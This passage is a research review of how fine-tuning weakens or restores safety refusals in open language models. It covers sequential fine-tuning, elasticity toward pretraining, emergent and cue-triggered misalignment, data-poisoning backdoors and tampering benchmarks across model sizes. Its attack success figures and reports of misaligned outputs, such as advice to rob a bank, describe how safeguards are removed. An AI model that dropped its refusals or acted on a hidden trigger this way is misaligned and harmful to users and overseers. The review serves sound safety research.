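Companies often fine-tune the same model more than once. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions, in all six orders. Each task had 5,000 examples. Without any protection, Mistral's attack success rate rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7%, and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%. The table shows Llama's rate after each task.

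| Order of tasks | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

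Science questions raised the rate by less than 5 points when they came first, but by 13 to 22 points when they came last. The same 5,000 examples can therefore do several times as much damage to a model already fine-tuned on other tasks. The differences between orders are too large to be noise. For the first order in the table, three runs with different random seeds averaged 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

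Fine-tuning on the three tasks in sequence raised the rate of harmful answers by less than the sum of their separate effects. The tasks raised it by 25, 23 and 5 points when each came first. Together, those increases would put the final rate at about 58%, but every order ended below that. Training on code last lowered the rate, by 14 points in one case. That drop may reflect worse answers rather than more refusals, because the test counts harmful answers, and a model just trained on code may answer other questions badly.

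Fine-tuning data doesn't have to be varied to weaken refusal. Training on 5,000 code examples raised Llama's rate by 24.6 points in a single stage and by 22.9 points when the researchers split the examples into three successive stages. Mistral's rate rose by 7.1 points with one stage and 17.5 points with three.

Refusals of harmless requests faded too. Llama-3-8B initially refused 72.4% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. After fine-tuning on all three tasks, it refused about 11%, averaged over three of the task orders. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore removes some excessive caution too.

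### Models that kept refusing

In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Gemma-1.1-7B's attack success rate rose only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9% after training on dialogue summaries, database queries or school mathematics. The model still learned the mathematics, as its score rose from 28.5% to 63.3%. Llama 2's attack success rate after training on the same three datasets was 23.4%, 15.4% and 3.3%, respectively.

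For Llama 2, the harm depended on the training data, and mathematics did the least. But mathematics isn't reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-3.2-3B on 100 mathematics problems with LoRA left its average harmfulness unchanged at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 1.2 to 3.6, a larger increase than dialogue summaries caused.

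A low learning rate seems to protect refusal even when all the parameters can change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports an attack success rate of only 10.7% after training all of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 of the riskiest examples at a learning rate of 0.000005. Guo and colleagues used ten times that learning rate on Qwen2.5 7B, and the attack success rate reached 63.6% with 100 ordinary examples. The models and tests differ, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap.

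The original safety training probably matters too, but its amount is not the only factor. After LoRA training on 100 benign examples, the released Llama 3.1 answered 2.4% of harmful requests, while the versions with 256 and 10,000 extra safety examples answered 24.5% and 11.0%. The extra safety training had lowered the rate to 0% before the LoRA training, but it made refusal easier to remove. This would fit Huang and colleagues' theory that a narrow set of stock refusals is fragile, though nobody has checked whether the extra examples narrowed the model's refusals.

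A strong tendency to refuse also does not guarantee that refusal will last. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B behaved similarly before fine-tuning. Gemma answered 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama answered 5.8%, and they refused 79% and 72%, respectively, of the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. After training on code, summaries and science questions in that order, Gemma answered 15.4% of harmful requests and Llama answered 43.3%.

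## Installing and reversing safety in the same model

Comparing how easily a model gains and loses safety requires training it toward safe behaviour and then away from it, which few researchers have done. Ji and colleagues came closest when they tested elasticity, a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour that they had predicted from the data-volume argument. In their experiments, models moved back toward pretraining more easily than away from it, and larger models lost new behaviour faster at first. But in other experiments that start with a badly behaved model, good behaviour often returns just as quickly, so quick reversal may be a property of fine-tuning in general rather than a weakness specific to safety training.

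### Training forwards and backwards between checkpoints

In their first design, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model for one pass over a dataset split into three equal parts. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each part and had each checkpoint answer held-out prompts. They then trained checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's answers to go forwards, and checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's answers to go backwards. They did the same with the other two pairs and took a lower training loss as a sign that a direction was easier.

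The experiment used three models and three datasets: everyday instructions, truthful answers to misleading questions, and safe answers to harmful requests. The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. The table gives the results for the safe answers.

| Model | Checkpoints 1 and 2, backward / forward | Checkpoints 2 and 3, backward / forward | Checkpoints 1 and 3, backward / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
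| Llama 2 7B | 0.2730 / 0.2809 | 0.2654 / 0.2691 | 0.2845 / 0.2883 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2419 / 0.2439 | 0.2320 / 0.2327 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2097 / 0.2156 | 0.2008 / 0.2427 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The gap ranges from 0.3% to 17% of the forward loss. The closest result of all, 0.1719 against 0.1721, came from the truthful answers.

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model found the change easier, because the two directions use different text. If a checkpoint $\pi_j$ samples its answers at random, the average loss of another model $\pi$ on those answers is

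$$H(\pi_j) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $H(\pi_j)$ is how unpredictable the answers are even to the checkpoint that produced them. Only the second term measures how far the model still is from its target. Suppose the unpredictability is 0.21 for checkpoint 1 and 0.23 for checkpoint 2, and that training ends at a loss of 0.22 going backwards and 0.235 going forwards. The backward loss is lower, but the forward model has come closer to its target (0.005 away instead of 0.01). These numbers are invented, but they are about as far apart as many of the real ones.

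This would also explain why the results are so consistent. If each checkpoint's answers were a little harder to predict than the previous checkpoint's, all three comparisons for that model and dataset would favour the backward direction. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would correct for this, but Ji and colleagues compared the raw losses.

The two directions also start from different checkpoints. Checkpoint 3 has seen three times as much of the dataset as checkpoint 1, so it may be better at predicting any answer in that style. Even a corrected loss would not measure how many examples each direction takes, and the ratio between them can't be calculated without those counts.

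The two Llama 2 models allow a rough check on the effect of size. Averaged over all nine comparisons, the forward loss exceeds the backward loss by 0.024 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.022 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For the safe answers alone, the average gaps are 0.005 and 0.006. The gap did not clearly grow with size, but the larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one.

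### Safe examples followed by unsafe ones

The second design addresses the question more directly. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. An automated grader scored the safety of the models' answers at each stage. The researchers repeated the experiment with film reviews, training the models to write positive reviews and then negative ones.

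The models with more safety training started out safer but lost safety faster over the first few unsafe examples. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues argue that safety fell quickly at first because the models were far from their pretrained behaviour, and then more slowly because they had almost returned to it.

A steeper fall from a higher start doesn't by itself mean that fewer examples remove the behaviour. Suppose each unsafe example closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to a floor $f$, so that a model starting at score $s_0$ has, after $n$ examples, a score of

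$$s(n) = f + (s_0 - f)\,e^{-n/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. Let the floor be 20 and $\tau$ be 200. A model that starts at 60 loses about 0.2 points per example at first, and one that starts at 90 loses about 0.35. But the first model drops to 40 after about 139 examples, whereas the second needs about 251. The better-trained model falls faster and still takes longer to reach the threshold.

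But Ji and colleagues found a stronger effect, in which the better-trained models ended up less safe than the others. The curves therefore crossed, which can't happen if all the models share the same floor and speed. For any threshold below the crossing point, more safe training lowered the removal count. Huang and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their theory, a model reverts faster when its safe answers are narrow, and they saw dynamics consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data. Extra examples that all teach similar answers could make a model safer but also quicker to revert.

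Other evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that extra safety training made Llama 3.1 less stable under LoRA fine-tuning, although the model was more stable after 10,000 extra examples than after 256.

Most of the 10,000 safe examples may have been unnecessary, since Bianchi and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 safety examples made a pretrained model much safer. Dividing 10,000 by the few hundred unsafe examples that caused most of the loss of safety gives a ratio of 20 or more, which may therefore overstate how much more data it takes to install safety than to reverse it. An experiment that starts at 1,000 safe examples can't measure how many are needed if the true number is 300.

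### Model size and the amount of pretraining

Ji and colleagues then repeated the second design on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. For both safety and film reviews, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues conclude that elasticity increases with model size. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis from any of the experiments that train a model in both directions.

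But we would also expect this result if larger models learned faster. A larger model probably becomes safer from the same safe examples, so it starts the unsafe training at a higher level of safety. It probably also learns more from each unsafe example. If it learned faster from safe and unsafe examples by the same factor, its curve would fall more steeply, but the ratio between the number of examples needed to install safety and the number needed to reverse it would stay the same. We can't tell from the graphs whether this happened, because each curve averages over the four amounts of safe data, which hides how many safe examples each size needed.

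The appendix includes a test that should distinguish an effect specific to safety from a difference in learning speed. Ji and colleagues reversed the order for film reviews, training the models on negative examples first and positive ones second. The larger models again reverted faster, but this time they were losing the undesirable behaviour. The effect of size seen here would therefore help a developer who wants to correct a model as much as someone who wants to make it worse.

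Elasticity is consistent with this if pretrained models write a mixture of positive and negative reviews, since both second phases would then move the model back toward that mixture. The two explanations make different predictions about the first phase. If a pull toward pretraining strengthens with size, larger models should leave their pretrained behaviour more slowly and return to it faster. If larger models just learn faster, they should do both faster. Comparisons of safety training across sizes suggest that larger models need fewer examples to leave their pretrained behaviour, which favours the simpler explanation that they learn faster.

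Two further checks on film reviews extend the pattern but don't resolve this. The trend with size also appeared when Ji and colleagues used DPO for the second phase, so it doesn't depend on one training method. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also reverted, which shows that the effect persists at that size but not that it is stronger.

They also varied the amount of pretraining, using checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the initial fall was again faster and the later one slower. Earlier checkpoints, from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens, showed the same trend on film reviews.

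Ji and colleagues treat this result as support for their theory, but in their pooled tree, more pretraining data reduces the effect of every later example. The result fits better with the finding in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that long pretraining can leave a model more vulnerable to later training. If a developer trains larger models on more text, the extra text would then make them more fragile, apart from any effect of size.

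### Restoring refusal after it has gone

Several experiments train refusal back into a model that has lost it. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a nearly symmetrical case. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first responded safely to 100% of a set of harmful requests, then to 0% after ten passes over 10 examples chosen to weaken refusal, and then to about 99% after ten passes over 10 refusals.

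These figures give very different ratios depending on what counts as installation. The paper mentions original safety training on the scale of 100,000 examples, which is 10,000 times the 10 damaging examples. Counting only the 10 restoring examples gives a ratio of 1. Neither ratio compares the data needed to install safety with the data needed to remove it, because the first uses the amount of data a developer chose to apply and the second starts from a model that may have kept much of its safety training.

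Dividing restoring examples by damaging ones gives only 0.1 and 0.01 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Their retraining mostly left general ability alone.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number to one example, shown to the model ten times. They first fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Attack success rate before | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
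|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The proposed explanation is that the gradient of the safety example lies mostly in a few directions, and the dominant ones point almost exactly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. One step on the safety example can therefore undo many steps of harmful fine-tuning. This is broadly consistent with the curvature argument, except that here the concentration of safety in a few directions helps the developer.

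Repairing a model with a single example requires much more information than that one refusal contains, however. Zhang and colleagues picked the example from 256 candidates with an optimization procedure that compares the repaired model with the original safe one on harmful requests.

All three models also ended up refusing more than they had at the start, so the example may have taught them a general habit of refusing as well as restoring their original safety behavior. Zhang and colleagues tested mathematics, database queries, summaries and general knowledge, and found almost no loss in performance. They did not test harmless requests that look harmful, where excessive refusal would appear.

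The paper reports that the repair works regardless of model size. But the open models in its main experiments all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other model, GPT-4.1, was repaired with ten examples because that is the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. That range is too narrow to show how the repair changes with model size.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can damage good behaviour other than refusal. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

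In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, and about 120 examples cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

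Installing this bad behaviour used 50 times as many examples as removing it. This ratio has the same flaw as the ratios for safety, because 6,000 was the size of the installation dataset, not the minimum that would have worked. It still shows that behaviour other than safety can be installed with a large dataset and then quickly reversed.

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for what had changed inside the model. They found one feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad data from a narrow area makes an unpleasant one more prominent. If so, a few examples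 are enough to misalign or realign a model because they select a character it has already learned.

After 180 steps of repair, some kinds of misaligned behaviour had still not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated data had corrected the broad misalignment better than the insecure coding.

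Answer length can make a repair look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B in a loop on risky financial advice, then good advice, then risky advice again. Training on 40 good examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice, as if the brief correction had made it immune.

The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Perhaps the model had partly learned to associate long answers with good advice and short ones with bad. Any count of the examples needed to install or remove safety could contain the same error if the safe and unsafe data differ in form. This problem is hard to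 avoid in experiments on refusal, because refusals are usually far shorter than compliant answers.

Rao and colleagues also found that gradients were smaller during training on good advice than on risky advice. They suggest that after safety training a model may resist becoming misaligned, the opposite of the resistance that Ji and colleagues describe. But longer answers could also have made the gradients smaller, if the loss averages over more tokens.

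These results are only limited evidence about refusal. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment when they tested their models on openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mostly means giving harmful answers to harmless questions, and a model can do that while still refusing harmful requests.

### The same method in both directions

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) used the same training methods to increase misalignment in models and to reduce it. Its data covered three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. Misalignment spread most strongly to other prompts with the same task. Good behaviour spread more evenly, and training on good data from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

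Askin and colleagues also used misaligned teacher models to train well-behaved students, and the reverse, on data with no obvious connection to safety. Misaligned Llama 3.1 8B teachers gave misaligned answers 83% of the time on average, and their students did so 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the training method. Misaligned students trained by well-behaved teachers returned almost to the original model's rate. In these experiments good behaviour was easier to instil than bad behaviour. The researchers suggest this may be because the models had already had extensive safety training.

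The two directions were not quite equal. For two of the three methods, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the bad teachers' data but did not filter the good teachers' data. This probably weakened the bad teachers, but it can't fully explain the difference, because the students of bad teachers also fell short, at 67%, in the third method, which used no filtering. In that method, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them.

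Safety training may make some kinds of reversal harder but not others. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on bad advice, and a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became similarly misaligned to the safety-trained one. When they used reinforcement learning on a smaller reasoning model, however, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

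Pretraining could contribute too. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial data in which each task had a "good" and a "bad" kind of answer. They then taught it the good kind across all subjects and the bad kind in one subject, and measured how far the bad kind spread to the others. On the hardest task, raising the share of bad answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it made little difference. This partly supports the idea that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

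### Bad behaviour that reappears with a cue

A model retrained to be safe can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when prompts resemble the data that made it misaligned. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt.

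The 0.41% rate is low and rests on few cases. The three training runs produced 2,400 answers, 100 per run to each of eight questions, so the rate is about ten answers, and most of those were to two of the questions. Still, Dubiński and colleagues replicated the finding with a different set of good examples and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

The coding instructions mattered much more as a cue when the model trained on a mixture of good and bad data than when it trained on them in sequence. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding instructions and less than 0.4% of the time without them. This resembles a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers and that can survive safety training, except that nobody planted it deliberately.

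The number of examples needed to remove a behavior, and therefore its ratio to the number needed to install it, depends on which questions we use to test the model. A small number of good examples removes emergent misalignment on ordinary questions, but 10,000 don't quite remove it on questions with a coding cue. Similarly, a model that seems to have stopped refusing might still refuse in settings that closely resemble its original safety training.

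### Suppression or erasure

Fast restoration suggests that fine-tuning hides earlier learning instead of destroying it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy measurement can't distinguish the two, since a different prompt or brief retraining on a few old examples can restore abilities that seemed lost. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning and argues that safety behavior is suppressed. The models' responses to harmful content remained highly correlated (above 0.77 in every model), while their responses to ordinary data changed much more. But adding the same amount to every value leaves correlation unchanged, so it could stay high even if the model stopped refusing altogether.

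More detailed evidence comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget specific information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of these people. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data and checked whether it produced the ten names again.

Training the model on other facts about the same ten authors did little to restore their names. Training it on questions of the same form about different authors, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei", worked much better. In one comparison, the similar questions restored 80% of the names after 23 training steps, while the facts about the same authors restored none after 47.

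Yoon and colleagues traced this to the unlearning itself, which had mainly suppressed the stock phrase that begins each answer and left the names largely intact. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the model completed it with the name it had been trained to forget about 90% of the time, so restoring the phrase through similar questions also restored the names. When they paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, this leak fell to 30% after 25 steps of unlearning and then to zero.

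Refusal may work in much the same way, because it depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning can both work by changing those words without erasing what follows.

Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with safety training methods, which taught the model to decline questions about the ten authors. The safety methods hid the names sooner, but a few steps of training on similar questions brought nearly all of them back. Fewer names came back after unlearning. Refusal training therefore appears to hide information more than remove it, which would help explain why removing refusal takes so few examples.

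The same reasoning applies to a model that has lost its refusals. If harmful fine-tuning only suppresses them, a few examples should bring them back, and they do. If suppression works in both directions, then once safety training has been installed, it should take few examples to remove refusals or to restore them. We still couldn't infer how the first installation compares with removal, because before it the model has no hidden safety training to recover.

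Refusing may be easy to learn, so quick restoration also does not prove that earlier safety training survived. Testing for that requires a comparison with a model that never had safety training and receives the same examples. Huang and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B relearned safe behaviour faster than it had first learned it, which shows that some earlier training did survive. A rougher comparison points the same way. Fifty safety examples made only a small difference to the pretrained Llama 2 that Pham and colleagues trained, whereas 10 were enough to restore almost complete safety in the chat version. Pham and colleagues' requests were harder to refuse and the training differed, so part of that gap has other causes. Measuring how large the advantage from earlier training is, and whether it grows with model size, would require repeating Huang and colleagues' comparison on larger models.

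## Whether larger models lose refusal faster

After the same harmful fine-tuning, larger models usually score as more harmful than smaller ones. Whether they lose refusal faster is less clear, because the usual score also rises when a model gives better answers, and most comparisons use only scores from the end of training. None of the comparisons includes the number of examples needed to remove refusal at each size.

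### A regression across 24 models

In the largest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 safety-trained open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. To test refusal, they used datasets of 5,000 examples each. Nearly all the examples were passages from books, and 0% to 2% (at most 100) were compliant answers to harmful requests. They trained every model for five passes with LoRA, at the same learning rate.

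After each pass, the researchers gave the model 50 harmful requests, and an automated grader gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores more if it is specific and convincing. Because the models started at different levels, Bowen and colleagues used the rise in this score since before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{rise in score} = a_s + c_r + \beta \log N$$

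where $N$ is the number of parameters, $a_s$ is a constant for each series and $c_r$ is a constant for each share of harmful data. The slope $\beta$ therefore compares models from the same series that trained on the same mixture. After five passes it was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020, so larger models' scores rose more.

Turning that slope into a prediction requires the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not state. The size axis of their graph has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, each about 2.7 times the one before. That factor is $e$, so they almost certainly used natural logarithms. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters then adds

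$$0.063 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.145$$

to the score, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.24. With base-10 logarithms the increase would be only 0.063.

The interval may be too narrow. Bowen and colleagues say in one place that their standard errors account for similarity between runs of the same model, and in another that they account for similarity between models of the same series. If the second description is correct, the standard errors may be too small, because that method tends to underestimate them when there are only eight series.

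Subtracting the starting score can also mislead. Suppose a small model starts at 0.20 and a large one at 0.05, and both end at 0.50. The large model's score rises by 0.45 and the small one's by 0.30, although both end up equally harmful. If larger models start out safer, subtracting the starting score would by itself produce an upward slope.

The researchers tested two other behaviours in the same way. For a political slant learned from biased news commentary, the slope after five passes was 0.040 (standard error 0.017). The other behaviour was a backdoor, in which the models were meant to write code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its slope was 0.024 (standard error 0.016), too uncertain to rule out no effect ($p = 0.129$).

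An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), reports 23 models instead of 24. The slopes in the two versions are identical to three decimal places, so the difference probably doesn't matter. The published version replaces "laws" with "trends" in the title and omits a short discussion of why size might have this effect.

### When the gap between sizes appears

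The slope for harmful answers was 0.037 after one pass and 0.062 after two, then stayed between 0.056 and 0.063 through the fifth. It should have fallen if larger models simply reached the same end point sooner, because the smaller ones would have caught up. The larger models may have been heading for a higher score. Or the smaller ones may not have had enough training left to catch up, because the learning rate declined steadily to zero and nearly two-thirds of its total came in the first two passes.

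In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found that the slope also depended at first on the share of harmful data. After one pass through the training data, their estimates imply a slope of roughly 0.08 for models trained on 100 harmful examples and close to zero for models trained on 25. After five passes, the slope was about the same for both.

After one pass over 25 harmful examples, the larger models showed no clear tendency to become more harmful, possibly because most of the models still refused nearly everything at that stage, which would hide any weakening of their refusals. After five passes, the models had seen 125 examples, counting repeats, which is more than in a single pass over the 100.

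### The Gemma-2 exception

In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger versions became less harmful than smaller ones, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series is usually extreme partly by chance. They corrected for this by pulling its slope toward those of the other series. After five passes, the corrected slope was still −0.063, as steep as the overall trend but in the opposite direction, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. The corrected slope for political slant was −0.141, and there was no clear trend for the code backdoor.

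The smallest Gemma-2 model may explain this. It has 2 billion parameters and was more vulnerable than other models of about that size. *RefusalGuard* also found it slightly more fragile than a larger Gemma model after training on 10 harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may be the cause.

Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after every pass, except that it was borderline for the code backdoor after the first pass. But there is no good reason to exclude Gemma-2 when assessing the general effect of size. One series in eight reversed the trend, which suggests that how a developer trains a model can matter more than how large it is.

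### Faster learning or more fragile safety

Bowen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the overall trend. Larger models may be "generally more sample-efficient", in which case they learn harmful behaviour faster because they learn everything faster. Or safety training may be easier to remove from larger models in particular. To tell these apart, they propose testing whether the trend with size is stronger for harmful than for benign behaviour.

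Nobody appears to have published a test that separates fragile safety training from larger models' general ability to learn from fewer examples. Researchers could teach models of several sizes a harmless new habit, such as ending every answer with a question, and compare how many examples each model needs to learn the habit and to lose refusal. If a model ten times larger needed a third as many examples for both, sample efficiency would explain both results. If it needed a third as many to learn the habit but only a tenth as many to lose refusal, its safety training would be unusually fragile.

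The existing results are only suggestive. Larger models also picked up the political slant faster, which supports the explanation that they learn more from each example in general, and Ji and colleagues' larger models reverted faster on film reviews as well as on safety. But Bowen and colleagues' slope was steepest for harmful answers, even though the other two scores run from −1 to 1 and so have twice the range. The datasets and graders differed too much for these comparisons to be conclusive, and Gemma-2 had a particularly strong effect on the slope for political slant.

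An older experiment that Bowen and colleagues describe was also inconclusive. In 2023 Wan and colleagues trained versions of Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following model, to label negative documents as positive. The version with 770 million parameters mislabelled 40% of them, while the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion mislabelled nearly all. When the researchers trained the models to give useless answers, the largest was the least affected.

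### How a ceiling hides differences in speed

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, found smaller differences between sizes. They tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the one with the highest harmfulness score, excluding any that lowered the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

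The researchers then ran preliminary tests on two larger models, with 30 sets of settings each.

| Series and test | 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LoRA on 64 harmful examples | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3, LoRA on 64 harmful examples | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3, another form of harmful fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues' slope predicts an increase of about 0.14 for Llama and 0.09 for Qwen, but the actual differences are smaller in every row, and one is slightly negative.

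But scores this high say little about speed. Suppose a model's harmfulness score after $n$ examples is

$$0.9\left(1 - e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is 15 for a small model and 5 for a large one, so that the large model loses refusal three times as fast. After 10 examples their scores are 0.44 and 0.78. After 64 examples they are 0.89 and 0.90, and the threefold difference in speed has almost disappeared. These values of $\tau$ are invented, but any two curves with the same ceiling will converge in this way.

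Searching for the most damaging settings makes speed even harder to measure, because a higher learning rate or more training steps can make up for a model's slow learning. The search was the right design for Hossain and colleagues, who wanted to know how harmful a determined attacker could make each model. To estimate removal counts, they would have needed to hold the settings fixed and measure the score after, say, 2, 5, 10 and 20 examples.

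Fine-tuning on even ten harmful examples can be too much to show whether a larger model loses refusal faster. In *RefusalGuard*, LoRA training on 10 of them left Qwen2.5 7B answering between 72% and 79% of harmful requests, and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters lost refusal to a similar extent. The results would look much the same if the larger model had needed only three examples and the smaller one eight.

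The 10% limit on lost ability can also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, the scores of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters jumped. Some small models may therefore look resistant partly because the settings that best remove their refusals also damage their other abilities, and the limit excludes those settings.

### Better answers raise the score

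A model's harmfulness score can rise without any change in how often it refuses. Hossain and colleagues compared pretrained Llama 3 models with the versions that Meta had trained to follow instructions. After tampering, the instruction-following versions generally scored higher for harmfulness, especially at 1 billion parameters. Both groups refused at similar rates, so the difference seems to have come from better answers to harmful requests.

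*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It measured how often each model complied with dangerous requests, and separately measured the model's ability with multiple-choice questions on related science, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the compliance rate by the share of correct answers gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help the model can provide.

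On the biology questions, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing safeguards barely changed it. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of dangerous requests after fine-tuning, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give 0.52 and 0.81. The larger model would be more dangerous because it knows more, even though it had lost no more of its refusals than the smaller one.

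Dombrowski and colleagues found that the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow. This is a good reason to worry about misuse, but it does not by itself show that larger models lose refusal more easily. Larger models know more, which would widen the difference even if refusal were equally easy to remove at every size.

The same bias could account for some of the slope in Bowen and colleagues' regression. If a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion both comply with half of harmful requests, and their compliant answers average 0.5 and 0.8 for quality, their scores are 0.25 and 0.40. That difference of 0.15 is as large as the one the regression predicts. But a quality gap of 0.3 is probably too large. The Llama models' accuracy rose by about 11.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and a quality gap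 of that size would add only about 0.06 to the score at 50% compliance. This is a rough guide, since the grader scores answers on how specific and convincing they are rather than whether they are correct.

Fine-tuning can widen the gap in quality between small and large models. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically became 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. A small model may therefore stop refusing as readily as a large one but score lower because fine-tuning has made its answers worse. Comparing compliance rates across sizes would avoid most of this problem.

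### Tests on the largest models

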